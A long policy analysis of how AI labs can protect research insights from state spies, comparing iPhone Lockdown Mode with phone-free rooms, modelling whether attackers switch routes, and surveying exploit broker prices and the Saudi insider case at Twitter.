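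MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) quotes Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty International's security lab, which examines victims' phones. He said his team had seen no evidence of mercenary spyware getting into an iPhone with Lockdown Mode on. Apple pays researchers twice the usual reward for finding a way past it.

A lab can't assume it would do as well. The makers of a kit meant for thousands of phones lose little by skipping the few that are hardened. A state that wants the secrets of one lab, where all staff use Lockdown Mode, has a much better reason to work on defeating that mode.

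### The mode is free, but using it takes effort

Lockdown Mode comes with every recent iPhone and takes a few taps and a restart to switch on. Most security measures that RAND recommends to labs take more effort. Supporters can therefore agree with sceptics that the mode adds only modest protection and still recommend it, because even a small reduction in risk is worth a few minutes per employee.

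The objection is that employees who switch the mode on have to live with blocked attachments and faulty websites. A researcher can exempt particular websites, apps and contacts, but Engadget warns that each exception leaves the phone a little more vulnerable. Others will switch the mode off. In the example of 200 employees, the risk was 33 percent when everyone hardened their phones and 89 percent when half did, so a lab that announces the policy but never checks that people follow it may get little of the benefit. Checking takes staff time, and people who are tired of one security rule may pay less attention to the next.

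Hardening can also make people overconfident. In November 2026 the research team Calif posted a video in which it appeared to hack an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. According to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), Calif sent the phone a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing system for nearby devices. Five days later Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded. The same report includes a warning that such a video would be easy to fake with AI.

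BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* calls the video the first confirmation that the mode can be fooled, but the evidence is too weak to support that claim. Even if the hack is real, the phone's owner had to accept the file, so it lacks much of the convenience that attracts states to remote attacks. Still, Lockdown Mode is software and may have flaws that nobody has reported.

An employee who thinks the phone is safe may also take more risks with it. If hardening cuts the chance of a successful phone attack from 30 percent to 10 percent, but researchers then hold three times as many sensitive conversations with their phones on the table, a spy will on average overhear as many conversations as before. A lab can avoid much of this by telling staff that hardening makes a break-in less likely but doesn't stop a spy from listening through the microphone if one succeeds.

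## The case for keeping phones away from sensitive work

A lab can also keep phones out of the rooms where researchers discuss secrets, and keep secret files and messages off the phones. A spy who breaks into a researcher's phone can then learn little from its microphone or contents. People who take this view don't object to Lockdown Mode, but they put separation first, because hardening only makes a break-in less likely, while separation limits what the spy gains from one.

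### How much a microphone can carry

The argument for separation starts from how little data a secret can take up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a 30-minute call as an example of how people can pass on an insight. At 150 words a minute, a researcher says about 4,500 words in that time, which makes a transcript of about 30 kilobytes. A recording at 16 kilobits a second, which is enough for clear speech, takes up 3.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one photo.

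The weights of a one-terabyte model are about 280,000 times the size of the recording. Reading them aloud at the researcher's pace, one character per byte, would take about 1,900 years. The phone can send the recording within seconds over its own mobile connection, bypassing the lab's network and its limits on outgoing data.

In meetings, researchers describe the main idea and say what they tried that didn't work, which the experts also counted as valuable. A spy who hears about the failures can save another lab months of experiments. Some insights are too long to share this way. Researchers rarely read code to each other, and a training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, would take about 33 hours to read aloud.

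Because eavesdropping alone can capture a short insight, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give audio and visual surveillance a much higher priority than RAND's earlier study of model weights did.

The list of 44 routes only partly supports the case against phones, however. Surveillance through nearby devices, including employees' phones, is one of the 38 routes taken from an earlier study. Some of the six new routes involve watching, listening or talking, and others involve former employees or poisoned training data that makes a model leak insights later. None of the six needs an employee's phone. The list shows that conversations and screens are vulnerable, but removing phones closes only one of the ways to spy on them.

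### How a lab separates phones from its secrets

Separation involves three main measures, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend all of them, the first from ISL3 and the other two from ISL4.

The lab first bans personal devices from research, even those that could connect through a secure link, and lets only computers and phones it owns and manages connect to the systems that hold insights. It can also block work email on phones or require a locked-down email app. A spy who controls a researcher's personal phone then finds no research files or work messages on it, unless the researcher has broken the rules.

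The second measure is a room or zone that staff enter without their own electronics. They leave phones, personal laptops, watches and USB drives in secure storage outside, and the lab checks that they have. This covers devices that a phone's hardened mode doesn't protect. In late 2025, for example, researchers disclosed that a flaw in a Google system for pairing Bluetooth devices could let an attacker connect to someone's headphones and eavesdrop.

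Keeping phones away from sensitive work also protects against dishonest employees. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop an employee from recording a meeting or photographing a whiteboard, but an employee whose phone is in a locker outside can take away only what they remember or write down. That is enough to leak a technique that can be described in a few sentences, but not a long piece of code.

Staff may not store or share insights through any mobile messaging app, even one with end-to-end encryption, because spyware on the sender's or recipient's phone could still read the messages. Encrypted apps are the right choice for ordinary conversation, but not for discussing a new training method.

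A lab can limit what each phone might pick up by sharing secrets with fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on it. In a lab that shares secrets only with those who need them, she gets a summary of how the data affects the result but isn't told the recipe, so her phone can't expose it.

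OpenAI reportedly does something similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* relays a *Financial Times* account of "information tenting", under which people working on the o1 project, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes the account to unnamed people close to the company.

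Safe Superintelligence, a startup with about 20 employees, goes further with visitors. According to Technology Magazine (2025), it reportedly makes job candidates put their phones in Faraday cages, which block radio signals. A phone in a cage can still record, and it could send the file once it was taken out. Phones therefore also have to be kept out of earshot, even when the meeting room itself has shielded walls.

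### How governments do it

The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Staff may not bring personal phones, smartwatches or USB drives inside. The US Intelligence Community's directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) set the same physical and technical rules for all the intelligence agencies' SCIFs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend applying its accompanying standard to the buildings where a lab keeps its most valuable insights.

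US government rules have allowed for exceptions to keeping portable devices out of secure rooms. In 2005 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Update to Director of Central Intelligence (DCID) 6/9* set standards for a programme that would let some devices in. A US defence checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025) also allows a device if a specialist in signal leakage has reviewed it and the responsible official has approved it. Without that approval, the checklist treats a portable device in a classified area as a medium-severity security failing, because a wireless device near a classified discussion could expose the discussion "either intentionally or accidentally".

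Such rooms take a long time to build. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that all SCIFs in the United States meet the 2010 directive's requirements by the end of 2028. Some evidently still didn't meet them nearly 15 years after the directive came out. A lab that wants rooms of this standard should expect years of work, but it could put a locker outside an ordinary meeting room in a few days.

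A lab would also find it harder than a government to keep secrets inside the room. Government staff work with documents marked as classified and can go to prison for discussing them elsewhere. AI researchers come from a field that values open discussion, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that researchers may not know which technical details the lab considers secret. A phone-free room helps only if people know which conversations belong in it, so the lab first has to label which insights are secret.

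### When separation protects more than hardening

Researchers also talk at home, at conferences and while travelling. Whether separation deserves first place depends on how often they discuss secrets there.

Suppose ten researchers know a training technique and bring their phones to every meeting about it. If the lab bans phones from those meetings, four of the ten still discuss the technique elsewhere with a phone nearby. A weaker attacker has a 5 percent chance of hacking each phone, or 1 percent if it is hardened. A stronger one has a 20 percent chance, or 15 percent if it is hardened. The table shows the chance that at least one hacked phone picks up a discussion of the technique. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes each phone is hacked independently of the others.

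| Measures | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 89% |
| Hardening only | 10% | 80% |
| Phone-free meetings only | 19% | 59% |
| Both | 4% | 48% |

Hardening lowers the chance that each phone is hacked, while phone-free meetings reduce the number of phones that can pick up the secret. Against the weaker attacker, hardening cuts each phone's chance of being hacked to a fifth, so phone-free meetings do better only if fewer than two of the ten researchers discuss the secret near their phones outside those meetings. The stronger attacker can often get past the hardened mode, so removing phones helps more.

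The case for separation is therefore stronger against the most capable states. For a lab worried mainly about governments that buy spyware, hardening may be the better first step. The two measures also complement each other, since hardening still protects a phone at a conference, and a phone in a locker can't pick up sensitive conversations even if a state has hacked it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend both the bans and hardened modes for any phone that staff use for insight-related work.

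### What a phone-free room leaves open

If researchers discuss a secret often, they will probably discuss it outside the room at some point. If they discuss a technique 20 times and each conversation has a 10 percent chance of happening outside the room, the chance that all 20 happen inside is only 12 percent. Spies will miss most of the outside conversations, but they need to hear only one to learn about the technique.

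A lab can extend the rules beyond the office, but the burden on staff grows as it does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe labs that allow remote work only from approved fixed locations and require permission for foreign travel. At the highest level, staff may not work on insights remotely or discuss them outside approved secure areas, and some might have to live on site. Few researchers would accept such conditions when other labs would hire them without them.

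Removing phones doesn't remove every microphone, because the lab's own laptops and most conferencing equipment have them too. In 2018, security researchers disclosed flaws that could have let attackers covertly monitor rooms through Crestron touch panels, which were common in conference rooms and hotels. Listening devices can also be hidden in gifts. The Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal in 1945, and US intelligence did not find the bug inside it until 1952. A lab that bans phones but never inspects the room may gain only a false sense of security.

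Spies can also steal information just by looking at it. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, security testers obtained sensitive information by looking at screens and papers in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The companies were not AI labs, but an AI researcher working on a laptop at an airport is no harder to watch than their employees were.

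Experts at the 2025 workshop behind the study consistently ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as the highest-priority threat. This counts against treating phones as the main problem, because a recruited colleague can memorize a secret in a phone-free room. It is also a reason to limit who is in the room, which protects against talkative or dishonest colleagues as well as hacked phones. Sharing a secret with fewer people probably does more to protect it than hardening phones or keeping them out of the room.

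Banning phones from a room also doesn't reduce the risk from phones used to approve logins, since a phone can approve a login from a locker or its owner's home.

### Whether the protection is worth the lost work

The experts disagreed about the more expensive measures. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against state attackers. They also disagreed about whether the added protection justified measures that slow research, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be disruptive.

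The workshop couldn't settle that, partly because few participants do the work. Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, while three specialised in human intelligence attacks. There is some evidence of the drawbacks at OpenAI, where tenting has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. In separate work on government rules for AI security, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

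The disagreement depends on how much strict separation slows research and how much it reduces the risk of theft, which a rough calculation can compare. If separation slows a lab's research by 10 percent, the lab loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would give a rival a full year of the lab's insights, the lab would lose up to 12 months of its lead. Separation is then worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points. A year's lead is a large advantage because between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a year's worth of stolen insights could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

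Most thefts would yield much less than a year's work. If a typical theft gives away a tenth of that, the lab loses 1.2 months of its lead, which is as much as it would lose in a year if strict separation slowed its work by 10 percent. The slowdown would also help every competitor, while a theft may help only one. Strict separation is therefore hard to justify unless a lab has insights whose theft would erase a large part of its lead at once.

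Keeping phones out of only a few meetings is easier to defend. If this slows research by 0.1 percent, cutting the yearly chance of that smaller theft by one percentage point is enough to justify it. A lab can do this without soundproofing or shielded walls, and can give staff a landline number for emergencies.

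## Do attackers simply switch to another route?

Sceptics and supporters of phone hardening disagree partly about substitution, where an attacker switches to another route when one becomes harder. If a state that fails to hack a researcher's phone bribes one of the researcher's colleagues instead, hardening has gained the lab very little. How much switching matters depends on whether the state tries every route at once or picks one, so each case needs its own model. The numbers in both models are illustrative. Real-world evidence about switching comes mostly from terrorism, fraud and ordinary crime.

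### An attacker who tries every route

The first model uses the earlier four-route formula, which assumes that a state tries every route and needs only one to succeed. If the phone, supplier and network routes each have a 30 percent chance of success and the insider route has a 40 percent chance, all four fail 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 20.6 percent of the time, so the chance of theft is 79.4 percent. The table shows what happens when hardening halves the phone route's chance of success, first in this lab and then in one that has already cut its other risks.

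| Insider, supplier, network | Theft with phone at 30% | Theft with phone at 15% | Gain from hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 79.4% | 75.0% | about 4 points |
| 10%, 5%, 5% | 43.1% | 31.0% | about 12 points |

Phone hardening helps more once a lab has closed attackers' other routes, because the gain depends on how often those routes all fail. They all fail 29 percent of the time in the first lab and 81 percent in the second, so the same hardening helps almost three times as much in the second.

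The same is true in reverse, because the formula treats all four routes alike. Work on the insider route lowers the risk more once the phones are hard to hack. In the example, hardening the phones alone lowers the risk by about 4 points, and closing the other routes alone lowers it by about 36. Doing both lowers it by about 48, which is 8 points more than the sum of the separate gains.

The formula also implies that a cut of a given size lowers the risk most on the route with the highest chance of success. In the first lab, taking 15 points off the insider route lowers the risk by 5.1 points, compared with 4.4 for the same cut to the phone route. If the two cuts cost the same, the lab should deal with insiders first.

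In this model the state already uses every route, so it has none to switch to. A real state has a limited number of people, and it can move those who would have worked on phones to recruiting an insider. If that raises the insider route's chance of success in the first lab from 40 to 45 percent, the gain from hardening falls from 4.4 percentage points to 2.3. If it raises the chance to 51 percent, the gain disappears.

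The model also leaves out the resources each attempt takes and what happens after one fails. A lab that catches a bribery attempt may tighten its other defenses, which would make the remaining routes harder.

The routes aren't independent either. Their success may depend on something they share, such as the skill of the state's intelligence service. In the extreme case, any service good enough to succeed on one route also succeeds on all the easier ones. The chance of theft then equals the chance of success on the easiest route, which is 40 percent in the first lab, and hardening phones doesn't reduce it. But a hacked phone can supply names and passwords that make the other routes easier, and then the formula understates the benefit of hardening.

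### An attacker who picks one route

The second model is about a state that compares the routes and uses only the best one. It values each route at

payoff = pV − c − dL,

where p is the chance of success, V is what the secret is worth to the state, c is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance of detection and L is what the state loses if someone detects it. The table compares two routes for a state that values the secret at 100. A phone attack is cheap and quiet, while recruiting an insider is likelier to work and much likelier to come to light.

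| | Phone | Hardened phone | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Cost (c) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of detection (d) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Payoff if detection costs the state 50 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Payoff if detection costs the state 200 | 24 | 9 | −25 |

When detection carries a penalty of 50 for the state, it first targets the phone, which has a payoff of 27, compared with 20 for the insider. Hardening reduces the phone's payoff to 12, so the state switches to the insider. This raises its chance of success from 30 to 40 percent, so hardening makes the lab more likely to lose the secret.

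This happens because the state had chosen the phone for being cheap and safe, not for its chance of success. Switching lowers the state's payoff from 27 to 20 and raises the chance of detection from 2 to 30 percent. The lab is also worse off unless each detection saves it at least about 36 percent of the damage a theft would do, for example because it catches the insider before much has left the building.

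If the state loses 200 when it is detected, bribing an insider is never worthwhile. The state keeps attacking through staff phones and succeeds half as often, which is what supporters of hardening hope for.

Changing only the cost of detection gives five different outcomes:

| Cost of detection to the state (L) | Before hardening | After hardening | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | Insider | Insider | Stays at 40% |
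| 25 to 79 | Phone | Insider | Rises from 30% to 40% |
| 79 to 650 | Phone | Phone | Falls from 30% to 15% |
| 650 to 1,400 | Phone | No attack | Falls from 30% to zero |
| Above 1,400 | No attack | No attack | Stays at zero |

So the sceptic can be right about a state that cares little about being caught, while the supporter can be right about one that cares a lot. Hardening backfires only in the second row, where the state is cautious enough to prefer attacking a phone but would still use an insider if phones were hardened.

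The value of the secret, V, matters just as much. The state prefers an insider to the phone when the extra chance of success, multiplied by V, exceeds the extra cost and risk. With a detection cost of 200, the extra cost and risk are 3 + 0.28 × 200 = 59. An insider's chance of success is 25 percentage points higher than that of an attack on a hardened phone, so the state switches if it values the secret at more than 59 ÷ 0.25 = 236. A state that would accept the lower chance of success for an ordinary secret may therefore recruit an insider for the lab's most important one.

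A lab can prevent the harmful switch by making the insider route a worse choice for the state than the hardened phone, even if it can't close that route completely. In the example where the state loses 50 if detected, cutting the insider's chance of success from 40 percent to just under 32 percent is enough. The state then stays with the hardened phone, and hardening lowers the risk of theft by 15 percentage points instead of raising it by 10.

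This model also leaves things out. It allows the state one attempt, while a real service could try the phone first and the insider a year later. It assumes a single planner who knows all the odds, but the units that hack phones and recruit agents may belong to different services that don't share targets or budgets. In that case, the phone unit might move on to another phone. Like the first model, this one treats the routes as independent, so the state can't use a hacked phone to find the right person to bribe. The answer also depends heavily on c, d and L, which are hard to measure for real operations.

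### What economists mean by the weakest link

Economics has a formal version of the idea that attackers go for the easiest way in. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three ways a system's reliability can depend on the separate efforts of several people. In the first, it depends only on their total effort. In the second, it depends only on the lowest effort, as a city wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the third, it depends only on the highest effort, as when a city has several walls and the tallest one is enough.

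Varian mainly studies the people who maintain the wall, each of whom would rather leave the work to someone else. When the wall is only as strong as the lowest effort, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing person, so everyone does only as much as that person. Reliability also falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome.

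Varian's result applies to a lab in two ways, although he did not write about spies choosing between phones and bribes. Staff who share a secret are like the people along the wall, and whether a spy learns it may depend on the one who never hardens a phone. The same is true of departments when one handles phones, another hiring, a third purchasing and a fourth the network. If the phone team does far more than the others, it may be strengthening a route that was already secure enough. Varian's remedy is a standard of care that everyone has to meet, with penalties for those who fall short. For a lab, that would mean a minimum level of protection on every route before anyone spends heavily on one.

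At the end of the paper, Varian adds an attacker whose effort counts against the defender's. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's costs to what it has at stake. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps trying. A lab facing thieves who want money may be in the first position. It may be in the second if the attacker is a government that thinks advanced AI will decide its military standing, because the lab's secrets may be worth more to that government than to the lab.

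Böhme and Moore (2010) describe switching in a model they call the iterated weakest link. In each round, the defender chooses which attack routes to block. The attacker then uses the cheapest open route, but only if the attack is profitable. The defender can respond by blocking that route, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest.

The paper's numerical example has 25 threats. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, each further one costs $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. When the defender knows all the costs, it does best to guard against the 11 cheapest threats, and it then suffers no attacks. The cheapest remaining attack would cost $26,000. If the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses, that attack would bring in only about $25,000, so the attacker has no reason to use any of the 14 routes left open.

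This partly answers the sceptic's point that a state always has another way in. An attacker stops switching when the remaining routes cost more than they would gain, so a defender doesn't have to close them all. But this depends heavily on how much the attacker gains from each success. If the same attacker gained $40,000, even the most expensive attack, at $39,000, would be profitable, and the defender's 11 measures would only move the attacker to the twelfth route.

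Böhme and Moore also found that a defender who is unsure which threat is cheapest can do well by waiting to see where attackers strike. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who adds protection over time starts with 9 measures, while one who does not starts with 12. Waiting leads to attacks in more rounds, 6.1 percent instead of 2.4 percent, but gives a much higher return on security spending, 52.8 percent instead of 31.2 percent.

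A lab should be careful about copying this strategy. In the example, one attack costs 2.5 percent of the value of a million-dollar asset, so the defender can afford to suffer a few and learn from them. But a lab can't get stolen weights back, and it may never notice a good phone attack, in which case it learns nothing.

### Hijackers after metal detectors

The best-known evidence of substitution comes from research on terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of each kind of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression to model how each count moved with past values of the others, and tested whether the counts shifted when governments introduced any of six policies.

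One of the six was the installation of metal detectors in airports. Hijackings fell afterwards, but Enders and Sandler found that kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges in buildings rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* says that an earlier study by William Landes looked only at hijackings and found far fewer in the three years after American airports installed the detectors in 1973. Enders found that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, had replaced them one for one, so counting only hijackings would have made the policy look like a clear success.

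A review summarised by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime prevention research, pooled several results and found that increased airport security was associated with about 6.8 additional attacks of other kinds per period. When the reviewers counted hijackings and other attacks together, they found no statistically significant effect. This is consistent with attackers switching entirely to other methods, but a real overall drop could be too small to detect in noisy data. Public Safety Canada says in its summary that there is almost no high-quality research on whether counter-terrorism measures work.

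Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack are complements, meaning they rise and fall together. Incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings after airports installed the detectors. If phone hacking and insider recruitment are complements for a spy service, hardening phones would reduce both.

States resemble these terrorists in some ways. They are organised, patient and able to plan different kinds of operation, and a secret that people discuss aloud can be obtained by more than one route, just as hostages could. But terrorists usually want publicity, and a kidnapping in the news is as useful to them as a hijacking. An intelligence service wants to stay undetected, so it has more reason to hesitate before replacing a quiet phone attack with a bribe that could end in a trial. In the second model, switching is most likely when attackers lose little by being detected,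 as was true of the terrorists.

Metal detectors were also nearly universal, so hijackers couldn't easily find another large airport without one. But a spy who finds one employee's phone hardened can look for a colleague whose phone isn't.

### Card fraud after chip and PIN

The closest cyber equivalent of the metal detectors is British bank card fraud, Böhme and Moore's main example. When UK banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops and domestic losses from lost and stolen cards both fell, as the banks had expected. They did not foresee how fast criminals would move elsewhere. Criminals kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud that needs only the card's details, as in online shopping, rose much more than the banks had forecast, and many of them later gave customers PIN readers for online payments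 too.

Criminals who run botnets (networks of hijacked computers) behave similarly. According to Böhme and Moore, they gather at the internet providers that do least about abuse and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down.

A lab's situation is more like the card example than the airport one, because the card fraudsters wanted to stay hidden and the defender was a company improving one control at a time. But the fraudsters' new routes were similar to their old one. A gang that could clone a card for use in Leeds could clone it for use abroad with the same equipment and contacts. Moving from phone hacking to bribery takes different people and skills, so a small group that rents spyware would find the switch harder than the fraudsters did, but a large intelligence service already employs both kinds of specialist.

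The fraudsters also moved to places that lacked protection. A spy might similarly switch from a hardened work phone to the same person's unhardened personal phone or tablet. A lab that hardens only the phones it owns would encourage this.

### What happens in ordinary crime

Criminologists call this kind of switching displacement, and their findings favour hardening. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks or changes to a building. They found 102 that could be checked for displacement, with more than 570 separate checks in total. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, reports the results by type.

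| Type of change | Checks | Displacement | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The last column counts cases in which crime also fell beyond what the measure covered, perhaps because offenders didn't know how far it reached. Overall, this was about as common as displacement. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of increases and reductions in a smaller group of 13 studies. Where crime did move to nearby places, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction.

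Reviewers found that offenders changed tactics in 11 of 49 checks, or 22 percent. This is the nearest match to a state that gives up on phones and tries a bribe. On this evidence, most offenders don't switch to another method when one is blocked.

The later paper *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of measures that covered larger areas and also concluded that displacement was not common.

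The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using these percentages only as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, so a figure of 22 percent means that 22 percent of the checks showed signs of some displacement, not that 22 percent of offenders changed tactics. The guide also warns that researchers can miss displacement when offenders move to crimes that victims rarely report. That problem would be much worse for espionage, since most state operations never become public.

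The larger difficulty is that a spy service is unlike the average offender in these studies. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether offenders switch depends mainly on three things:

- how motivated they are
- how familiar they are with other targets and methods
- whether other opportunities are close at hand

A casual shoplifter who finds the local shop's goods locked up won't usually travel across town to steal. Career criminals are more likely to carry on, and highly motivated ones may learn new skills to do it. An intelligence service under orders to get a lab's secrets is highly motivated, and its officers have recruited agents and broken into networks before. The lab controls only the opportunity, which it can reduce by closing the other routes. A state's rate of switching is probably well above 22 percent for the secrets it wants most. It may be more likely to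 give up, as the shoplifter does, on a secret it only finds interesting.

Changes of target were more common than changes of tactic, and they raise a different problem for AI labs. A state that can't get into one lab's phones may try those of a competitor that has discovered similar techniques, and still get much of what it wanted. Hardening one lab therefore protects the public less than hardening every lab that holds comparable secrets. Coruna, the iPhone exploit kit that stopped when it detected Lockdown Mode, made it easy to switch targets, because its criminal users could wait for the next visitor who didn't have Lockdown Mode on.

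### Saudi Arabia used both insiders and spyware

Saudi Arabia's pursuit of dissidents on Twitter, now X, is a rare public case in which a state reportedly used two of the four routes. Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter from 2013 to 2015 and managed its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a US legal organisation, he used internal tools from 2014 to look up Saudi dissidents' email addresses, phone numbers and internet connection data. He passed this information to a close aide of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

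Prosecutors said Abouammo received a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. They accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of looking into thousands of accounts. Middle East Eye reported that Alzabarah left the United States and did not stand trial with Abouammo.

In August 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and other offences. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Twitter employee took bribes to obtain user info for Saudi official* (2022) reported that the jury acquitted him of several fraud charges and that he was sentenced to three and a half years. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, but the ruling did not affect his conviction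 as a foreign agent.

In 2018 Citizen Lab separately reported that an operator it linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, with NSO's Pegasus spyware.

The case weakens the supporters' argument that a government which has to buy its spyware may have few other ways to get in. Saudi Arabia is a well-known example of such a government, and it was paying a Twitter employee years before that infection. He worked with prominent users and was neither an engineer nor a senior executive, but his ordinary access was enough.

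It isn't evidence that Saudi Arabia switched routes, though. The bribes came before the infection that Citizen Lab reported, and nothing in the public record suggests that hardened phones drove the Saudis to bribery. The two routes also gave them different information. An infected phone exposes one dissident's conversations, while an employee inside Twitter could look up details that many users had given the company. A state that needs both kinds of information will use both routes, so the first model is a better description than the second.

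An AI lab's secrets divide in a similar way. A state that hacks a researcher's phone can learn what the researcher says, while an employee with the right permissions can copy code and internal documents. Hardening the phone protects those conversations unless the state also has an insider who took part in them. It doesn't stop an insider from copying files. Twitter could have hardened every phone in the company and still lost those records, because Abouammo looked them up with the tools he used for his job.

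## Are the other routes costlier and easier to detect?

Supporters of phone hardening can argue that it helps even if a state switches to another route, as long as that route costs more or is more likely to expose the state. Published prices don't support the claim about cost, because brokers offer far more for phone exploits than for the tools that break into company networks. The claim about exposure is better supported. Insider, supplier and network operations are discovered, sometimes within weeks. But others have run for more than a year, and the governments responsible have usually faced few consequences after discovery.

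### What brokers offer for a phone exploit

Brokers buy exploits from developers and resell them to governments, and some publish the prices they offer. Their highest offers are for zero-click exploit chains that take over phones. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects several price lists from early 2026. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* and Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) cover offers from 2024 and 2025. Apple pays for the same kind of chain so that it can fix the flaws, and has announced that it was doubling its top reward (Apple, 2025).

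| Buyer | Date | Top offer for a zero-click chain |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | Last published list | $2.5 million for Android, $2 million for iPhones |
| Operation Zero (Russia) | 2023 | $20 million |
| Crowdfense (United Arab Emirates) | 2024 | $9 million if it arrives by text message |
| Advanced Security Solutions (United Arab Emirates) | August 2025 | $20 million for any phone, by text message |
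| Crowdfense | Early 2026 | $7 million for iPhones, $5 million for Android |
| Apple | Since November 2025 | $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses |

Apple was still offering the same amounts in August 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). The brokers' offers have climbed quickly. Crowdfense's limit rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024. Arghire, who covered Operation Zero's offer, attributes the broker's interest in whole exploit chains to better defences in modern phones, which limit what an attacker can do with a single zero-day.

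A $7 million chain would use 70 percent of the budget of an OC4 operation, the kind that leading state hacking groups run, and 0.7 percent of an OC5 budget. A $20 million chain would cost twice the OC4 budget.

Few states pay these amounts for an attack, though. An advertised offer is the most a broker will pay for the best product, and the seller of an ordinary exploit chain gets less. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) warns that public discussion routinely mixes up four kinds of price, and puts the broker's commission at about 15 to 17 percent. If a broker pays a researcher $7 million and keeps 15 percent of the sale price, the buyers pay about $8.2 million in total. But Crowdfense sells to a group of clients, so each may pay only part of that. A state can also rent finished spyware from a company such as NSO or have its own staff write the exploits.

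Apple's reward is a poor guide for a different reason. Apple buys flaws to fix them, while a broker's customers pay for flaws that stay secret and keep working. TrendAI, which runs a programme that buys flaws and reports them to the makers, estimates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much for a phone exploit chain as its own hacking contest does.

Apple's bounty categories give a rough measure of what hardening is worth. They double the reward for getting past Lockdown Mode, which would raise the top payment from $2 million to $4 million. If the flaw is also in a test version of the software, the bonus rises to 150 percent, for a total of $5 million. Apple sets these bonuses itself, so they reflect how much it wants to hear about such flaws, not what a state would have to spend.

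### What one more attack costs a state

RAND objects to estimating the cost of an attack from the price of its tools, because a state that already has exploits, servers and trained staff pays only for the extra work of attacking one more target. RAND also cites a claim that North Korea spends around $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A $7 million exploit chain would be about 1 to 2 percent of that, and the state could use it many times.

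Each use also risks losing the tool, so the expected cost of one more attack is

cost = m + qR,

where m is the cost of staff and servers for one more target, q is the chance that the attack exposes the tool, and R is what it costs to replace it. The table assumes that m is $20,000, that an ordinary chain costs $7 million to replace, and that a chain able to beat Lockdown Mode costs twice as much, in line with Apple's bonus. The figures for m and q are invented.

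| Chance that one use exposes the tool | Ordinary phone | Hardened phone | Extra cost from hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $27,000 | $34,000 | $7,000 |
| 1% | $90,000 | $160,000 | $70,000 |
| 10% | $720,000 | $1,420,000 | $700,000 |

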